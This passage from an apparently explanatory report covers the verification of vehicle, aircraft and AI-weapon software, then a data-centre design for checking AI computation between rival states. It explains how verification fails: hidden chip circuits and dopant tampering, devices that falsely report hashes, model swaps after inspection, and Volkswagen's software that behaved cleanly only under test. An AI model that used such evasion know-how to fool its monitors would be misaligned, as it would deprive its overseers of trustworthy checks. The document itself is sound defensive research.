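ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), a guide to a similar Indian standard, also puts installation after the approval. The manufacturer then updates the vehicle's declaration of conformance.

The first step matters most because the manufacturer alone decides whether an update affects any approval. If it decides that the update doesn't, it can install the update without notifying the authority. The authority has to review such decisions periodically, but may look at only a sample. An update that was wrongly judged not to affect any approval could therefore be installed on every car of that type before anyone outside the company examined the decision.

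### Who checks the installed software

The regulation requires the manufacturer to have a way to verify that the software versions on a component match the RXSWIN. The authority or its technical service tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer does what its documents describe. Authorities can also ask for the register when they approve a vehicle, order a recall or carry out periodic inspections.

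An inspector could therefore read RX157-08 from a car and look it up. But the car's own software reports the number, so the "lying endpoint" problem applies here too. A workshop could alter the braking software and leave the number unchanged. Glama's copy requires manufacturers to protect the number against unauthorised changes, and some may do this very well. But manufacturers explain their methods to the authority in confidence, so outsiders can't judge them. The protection also doesn't constrain the manufacturer, which decides which changes are authorised.

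Responsibility can also be split among authorities. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German report of a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's update system and another approved the vehicle. This caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany proposed that one authority do both. In a written reply, the UK warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that work with several authorities.

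The original regulation left the use of RXSWINs to the manufacturer. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an interpretation document for the newer "01 series" concludes that a manufacturer updating cars already on the road needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update, except for systems it doesn't plan to update. Other regulations, including those on brakes and steering, need matching provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* (2026) shows that UN experts were still working on these in September.

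### The 2026 rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, while a Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

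Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

In the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a "safety case" and monitoring of cars in use. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers also have to combine simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Cars have to record data about safety-related events.

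Authorities should learn far more from this about how a car drives than they could from a hash, but it does much less to establish which software is driving. AUTOCRYPT's summary refers to Regulation No. 156 for software updates and doesn't mention rebuilding from source or reports signed by hardware.

How the rules should treat AI models is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises an October paper from Japan on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan's concerns include the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident and reproducibility, which here refers to the model's behaviour, not the build.

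A Dutch proposal from the same month would regulate AI through the manufacturer's own processes for data, testing and changes. Model updates would be faster because they wouldn't need re-approval. But they wouldn't need a new RXSWIN either, so a car could get entirely different weights and keep the same number.

### Aircraft software and DO-178C

Aviation comes closer to requiring a rebuild. Developers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard, which regulators in the United States and Europe accept as a way to show that the software is fit for certification. DO-178C sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do, with Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

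In a conformity review before certification, the developer's quality assurance staff must establish, among other things, that the executable code can be regenerated from the archived source code. The developer also has to record the build instructions and the versions of the compiler and other tools. ACM Queue describes "defined and repeatable" activities and work products as a key point of DO-178B, the earlier standard which DO-178C replaced.

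DO-178C does not require a regenerated program to match the original bit for bit. If the build includes the date, for example, the developer could explain that the files differ for that reason. An exact match would be more convincing, especially because the developer tested one particular file, and the test results may not apply to a regenerated file that differs for unknown reasons.

The source code normally stays with the developer, and airlines and passengers get no means of repeating the build. The certification authority receives at least a plan, an index of the software's configuration and a final summary, and it can ask to inspect the rest. Much of its review concerns how the developer works. For example, *AC 20-115D*, guidance from the US aviation regulator (FAA), sets conditions for companies that want to keep using their older development processes. They must have used these processes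 before on certified software of at least the same level, and may have to show that they resolved earlier audit findings. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* sets similar conditions for Europe.

For Level A software, developers also have to examine what the compiler adds. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* explains that they must trace the compiled code back to the source code and separately verify any code they can't trace. Thompson's back door would be code of this kind. AdaCore's study does the tracing for one version of a compiler, so that its customers don't have to do it all themselves. Such a general study would probably miss a back door that the compiler inserts into only one particular program.

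Compared with the four links that connect source code to a running device, both sets of rules have gaps:

| Link | Cars under Regulation No. 156 | Aircraft software under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| People have read the source code | Staff of the manufacturer and its suppliers | The developer's staff, and the authority if it asks |
| Somebody has rebuilt the file | Not required | The developer must be able to regenerate it |
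| The verifier can predict the measurement | The manufacturer's register has versions with checksums or hashes | The developer keeps build records and part numbers |
| The device sends a signed report | Not required; the car gives a number through its OBD port | Not required |

### Why manufacturers prefer the present rules

The car rules assume that the manufacturer is mostly honest but might make mistakes, and that it has to protect its cars from hackers. This is reasonable because a carmaker is easy to find and has a great deal to lose if an authority withdraws its approval. A city has less reason to assume that a small robot operator is honest.

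Manufacturers also need to release updates quickly, because a security fix delayed for weeks leaves cars exposed. digital.auto's *Continuous Homologation Software defined Vehicles* sets out a framework for approving cars whose software keeps changing. The companies behind it include the supplier Bosch and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland. Rebuilding the software need not add much delay, but reading the changes takes longer, and a reviewer might have to do it for dozens of controllers in each car model.

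Suppliers write much of a car's software and often deliver only compiled files, so the carmaker may be unable to rebuild that software. British officials have considered letting suppliers get their own approval for an automated driving system, which carmakers could then install in different vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper lists independent audits among the benefits. It also lists the risks that companies may withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility may become unclear.

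Trade secrets are a weaker objection to outside checks, because under Regulation No. 156 manufacturers and suppliers must already give authorities enough confidential information to make the required checks. A technical service could rebuild the software under the same terms, or the supplier could use an attestable build and keep its source code secret.

The regulation requires approval documents to remain available for at least 10 years after production of a vehicle type ends, but many cars stay in use longer than that. It also doesn't require anyone to keep the compilers and libraries needed to rebuild the software after a crash. DO-178C's archive is a better model for preserving them.

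### The case for outside checks

The main argument for outside checks is that manufacturers sometimes cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only while it ran. Comparing hashes wouldn't have exposed this, because the cars were running the manufacturer's official software. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road. Independent reviewers with the source code might have found the cause sooner, but only if a rebuild had shown that the source matched the software in the cars.

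Independent checks would also help countries that rely on each other's approvals. At a UN meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether a provision in draft Regulation No. 185 on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. With a published hash that several laboratories had reproduced, the other countries could do their own checks.

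Manufacturers already have to keep registers of software versions, and authorities exchange documents through a secure database called DETA. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 23 authorities have uploaded about 153,300 approvals to it. Regulators could build on this by requiring cryptographic hashes in the registers, having technical services reproduce them, and sharing the results through DETA. They could start with the few controllers that steer and brake, where a hidden change would do the most harm.

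Inspectors would also need signed measurements to learn what a particular car is running, so each of those controllers would need a root of trust and a signing key.

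## AI-enabled weapons and arms control

A carmaker that hides a change from the authorities can lose its approval, but rival states answer to no such authority, so each would want its own proof of what the other's weapons do. Suppose two states agree that their armed drones may use AI to fly, but that only a person may order a drone to fire. Each state would operate its own drones and verify the other's. Neither can demand the other's source code the way a city can when it licenses a robot, and anything one state learns about the other's drones could help it shoot them down.

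### Inspecting only the parts that AI must not control

Many experts assumed that an inspector would have to read all of a weapon's software, because a hidden AI program could control the trigger from any part that nobody had examined. No military is likely to allow that. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed a narrower inspection. A drone consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release, and the two states could sort them into two groups:

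- **Verification zones** are open to inspectors. They contain the functions that AI must not control, such as weapons release.
- **Quarantine zones** stay closed. Inspectors simply assume that they contain AI.

The inspector then traces where the commands to the weapons come from. The drone passes if the command to fire can come only from an open subsystem that relays a person's orders, and fails if a closed subsystem can send it.

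The operator can separate the zones by leaving out the wires between them, or by sending every command through a "checkpoint", a small program that accepts only certain commands from certain sources. For example, it could let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapons but block its commands to fire. A checkpoint would probably be the easiest program on the drone to rebuild and measure. But most existing weapons have closely connected subsystems, so engineers would have to redesign them to separate the zones.

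Mittelsteadt also suggested a quick first check for specialised AI chips. This check could miss some AI-controlled devices, because ordinary processors can run AI programs too, often more slowly but perhaps fast enough for a small drone. It has also become less useful because many ordinary phone processors now include circuits for AI.

An operator could change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt therefore proposed that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash on later visits, or that a device on the drone hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. Either way, the inspectors face the "lying endpoint" problem if the drone's own software supplies the code for hashing.

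A sensor could instead pick up the faint electromagnetic radiation that processors give off and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. In a study funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing chips, power lines, radar jammers and permitted updates also change the pattern.

Mittelsteadt didn't expect any of these methods to stop all cheating. The report uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted verification to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond.

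### Four things an operator could try to prove

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined a wide range of possible agreements on AI. For mobile devices they concentrated on weapons, because there the conflict between openness and security is at its worst. They divide the life of such a device into three stages:

1. Developers train the AI model and test it.
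2. Technicians install the model in a device, which Harack and colleagues call "pairing".
3. The operator activates the device and uses it.

They then consider four kinds of proof:

| What the operator tries to prove | How | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI controls only permitted functions | Inspectors examine the design and the drones | A program elsewhere can send the forbidden command |
| The drone can't perform the banned act | Show that its hardware is too weak | Inspectors learn design secrets |
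| A compliant model is installed | Test the model, then identify it on the drone | The operator can replace it later |
| The drone's use followed the rules | Build limits into the chip, or keep logs for later review | The records contain military secrets |

Mittelsteadt's zones are a way to provide the proof in the first row. Neutral inspectors could stand in for the rival state, but they might have to repeat the physical check on every drone of the type. Even then, an automated system on the ground, rather than a person, could radio the command to fire. Harack and colleagues think the limit would still have some value, because the drone would have to stay in contact with the ground, which jamming often makes impossible.

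A drone's hardware can rule out a capability regardless of what software it runs. If its processor, memory, internal connections or power supply is too weak for full autonomy, no software update can make it fully autonomous. But AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, so a processor that is too weak today may be strong enough in a few years.

Both kinds of proof require the operator to reveal how the weapon is built, and an enemy can use almost any such detail to design countermeasures. Researchers have proposed ways to compare nuclear warheads without revealing their design. Harack and colleagues think similar methods are possible in theory for AI-enabled weapons, but they consider them speculative.

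### The software update problem

Reproducible builds and measured boot would help most with proving that a compliant model is installed. The drone would sign a report of the control program and weights it had loaded, as the delivery robot does. The verifier would rebuild the program from source or, if the source is secret, rely on certificates from an attestable build. With the toy numbers from the robot example, the report should contain 73.

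A match shows only what the drone had loaded when it signed the report. The operator can change a device after the verifier has approved it, which Harack and colleagues call the "software update problem". A ban on changes would be hard to accept because armed forces have good reasons to update weapons often, for example when an enemy starts using a new kind of jamming. A new hash is therefore not evidence of cheating, and the verifier would have to approve each new version.

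**Repeated inspections.** As with the robots, an operator with some warning can reinstall the approved model before an inspector returns. As a possible remedy, Harack and colleagues describe hardware that keeps a permanent list of every model it has loaded and when. The inspector would see the forbidden model on the list even if the operator had since removed it. But the operator has the drone to itself between visits and can try to alter this hardware.

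More frequent checks work better in a data centre, where machines can answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds to show that nobody has replaced them. A drone that answered such challenges in flight could reveal its position.

**Encrypted models.** Enemies sometimes capture drones or collect the wreckage. This gives the verifier an inspection that the operator can't refuse, but it also lets the verifier copy an unprotected model. The least speculative design that Harack and colleagues describe would allow the check without the theft:

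1. The two states test a model and record its hash.
2. At a site that both states monitor, technicians load that model onto the drone.
3. The drone encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and the inspectors record the hash of the encrypted copy.
4. Later, inspectors get the hash again, from the drone or possibly from its wreckage, and compare the two.

The rival can then confirm that the model is the same without being able to read it. But every update would require another trip to the site, which might be impractical during a war. Because each drone has its own key, each encrypted copy would have a different hash, so the rival could count the drones from a plain list of the hashes. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or site of this kind. They estimate, very roughly, that several years of focused work might produce them.

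A stricter design would bind the model to the chip so that the operator could never change it. Engineers would enclose the chip in a material whose tiny irregularities produce the encryption key, so that drilling into the enclosure would destroy the key. After loading the model, they would blow fuses inside the chip so that it could never accept another. This would solve the update problem, but it would also prevent engineers from correcting dangerous faults. Heat or vibration might also deform the enclosure during ordinary use, which would destroy the key and disable the drone.

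**Licences.** A chip could instead refuse to run any model that isn't licensed for that specific chip. The two states could then allow updates by testing and licensing each new version. But no reliable licensing system for such chips exists yet, and no state at war would want to wait for its enemy's permission. The operator could issue the licences itself and let the rival see each one. The rival would then learn of a forbidden model, but couldn't stop the operator from using it.

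### Logs committed now and opened later

Rules about how a weapon is used are harder to check, because they depend on what happens in the field. A few simple rules can be built into the hardware. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers, for example, must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that they can't guide missiles. A drone's chip could similarly check its AI model's actions and disable the drone if they break a rule.

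Harack and colleagues see three difficulties. The checks use computing power the drone may need for other things. Because they run on the operator's own drone, the operator can study them and find ways around them. And armed forces may refuse any weapon that could switch itself off in battle.

The alternative is to record what happens and review it later. The drone hashes its records as it makes them, and the operator gives the rival only the hashes. After the mission or the war, the operator opens the records to a neutral review. The operator can't change the records before then without detection, because the changed versions wouldn't match the hashes.

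The hashes take up very little space, but the records may take up a lot. A drone that records video at 5 megabits per second and makes one 32-byte hash every second would produce less than 3 MB of hashes and 54 GB of video a day. On a month-long mission, it would need about 1.6 TB of storage. The operator could keep the records at a base instead, but the rival would then have to wonder whether they were the drone's real data.

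A short entry, such as "fired, approved by a person", is as easy to guess from its hash as the robot's speed cap, so the drone has to add a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

Even the hashes can reveal military information. If every drone sent its own hash, the rival could count the drones and see when they were active. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hashes in daily or weekly batches, or combining those of many drones in a hash tree and sending the rival only the root.

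A more basic problem is that drones often don't come back. A missing record is suspicious in a data centre, but an operator in a war could lose some records in crashes and claim to have lost others that would show a violation.

The review would ideally run on a computer that reports only whether the drone followed the rules. This might work for a simple question, such as whether an order to fire came from an authorised person's console. Writing a program to assess whether an attack was lawful would be much harder, because lawfulness can depend on what the commander knew and how many civilians were nearby. Human reviewers could judge such questions better, but they would learn about the operator's tactics, staff and equipment.

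A delay of several years would make much of that information less sensitive. Harack and colleagues think that even such a late review might deter some misuse. However, it wouldn't meet Nitze's standard, because the verifier would learn of a violation too late to respond.

### How far verification could get in five years

Harack and colleagues rate our ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about data centres, where rules on computing can't be verified today but could be after the same five years. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and a more robust system covering more of the world's computing power might take one to three years of intense work.

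These are judgements, and nobody has tested them by building such a system between rival states. But the distinction between weapons and data centres seems well founded, because a data centre stays in one place and its owner can admit inspectors without showing them how a weapon works.

Diplomats are also discussing less demanding measures for weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, each state currently applies its own interpretation of the rules to its own weapons, and other countries see almost none of the details.

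### Why a rival's chip is hard to trust

Even if the operator publishes the drone's source code, the verifier rebuilds it, and each drone signs a report with the expected value, the verifier still has to trust the chip that took the measurements and signed the report. If the operator's own engineers made that chip, they could have added a hidden circuit that reports the expected value whatever the drone is running, and the verifier wouldn't find it by reading and rebuilding the software.

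The operator would worry that a chip made by the verifier might contain a hidden circuit that could leak the drone's position or disable it on the first day of a war. A chip from a neutral company may satisfy neither side, because a government could secretly pressure the company or break into its factory.

Inspecting a finished chip doesn't solve this. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. One destructive method photographs and removes the layers one at a time. Even if this works, it shows only that the destroyed chip was good, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

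Testing a random sample helps only if the operator has tampered with many chips. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chips have a hidden circuit and the verifier destroys 50 chosen at random to test them. The verifier has about a 60% chance of finding none of the altered ones, even if the test never misses a hidden circuit.

Some alterations are also very hard to see. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with a chip by changing only the impurities that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. Because the components and layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

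The two states could use older, simpler chips, which inspectors can image reliably, but these may be too slow to run a drone's AI model. They could also design and make a modern chip together, but chip companies and their governments guard the necessary trade secrets closely.

### A data centre without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya's paper, a working draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, describes a design for data centres that relies on guarding the building and repeating a sample of the computations. The design is meant to work without either state having to trust a chip from the other.

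The operator groups its AI servers into units that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The checks then work like this:

1. A splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, copies the light in each cable to a recording device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself and calculates the same hashes, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
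3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching traffic and explain what the servers were computing.
4. Inside the data centre, at least three separate computers repeat the computation. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two states investigate.

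A compromised computer can't approve a false record alone, because the others would give a different answer. It also can't easily send out the operator's secrets, because the operator sees everything that leaves. The operator's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. The only parts that both states have to inspect and trust, such as the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, contain no digital logic.

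The computers that repeat the work need fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully. Cankaya would therefore have a small, simple computer supervise each fast one. The small computer passes on the input but not the operator's claimed answer, so an AI chip that has been tampered with can't copy that answer. The method works only if repeating a computation gives exactly the same result, so the operator has to record details such as the batch size.

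Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false record is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. Cankaya assumes that the operator wants to stay in the agreement and cheats only if it expects to go undetected, so even a moderate risk of discovery can deter it. But a mismatch can also come from a faulty chip or a software error, and the states would have to agree in advance how to tell these from cheating.

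Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya asks other researchers to look for flaws and lists open questions, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them. The aim is to use mostly existing parts and to keep the cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the AI hardware.

### Why the design doesn't fit a drone

The data centre's chips do not have to be trusted, because people monitor the building. Guards and cameras record who enters and which machines they touch, sensors detect unexpected radio signals and sounds, and inspectors from both states check the cables. But once a drone leaves its base, the only people near it may be the operator's own soldiers, who could open it and replace a part without any witness from the other side.

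The design also depends on monitoring every connection. In the data centre, a strong radio signal from a server is a reason for an alarm, but a drone needs its radio to receive orders. A soldier could also send a secret command through the drone's camera by flashing a light in a pattern that its software recognises, and a tap on the radio would not detect it.

A rival's equipment would also be harder to accept on a drone than in a data centre, where a tap built by the verifier can sit behind the operator's filters and its power use and weight hardly matter. Every extra device on a drone reduces its range or payload. The operator would also have to carry its enemy's electronics into battle and be sure they couldn't reveal the drone's position.

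The states could do some of the verification in places they can guard. Training and testing the model, the first stage in a weapon's life, takes place largely in data centres, where Cankaya's method could show which model the operator had trained. Computers at a monitored base could also use the logs of returning drones to repeat the drones' decisions. The verifier would still lack reliable evidence of which model each drone ran in flight.

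A fixed weapon, such as an air-defence battery around a city, would be easier to monitor because guards and sensors could stay beside it. But the operator would have to let its rival's inspectors work at one of its most sensitive military sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from such sites so that inspectors can visit the computers without coming near the weapons.
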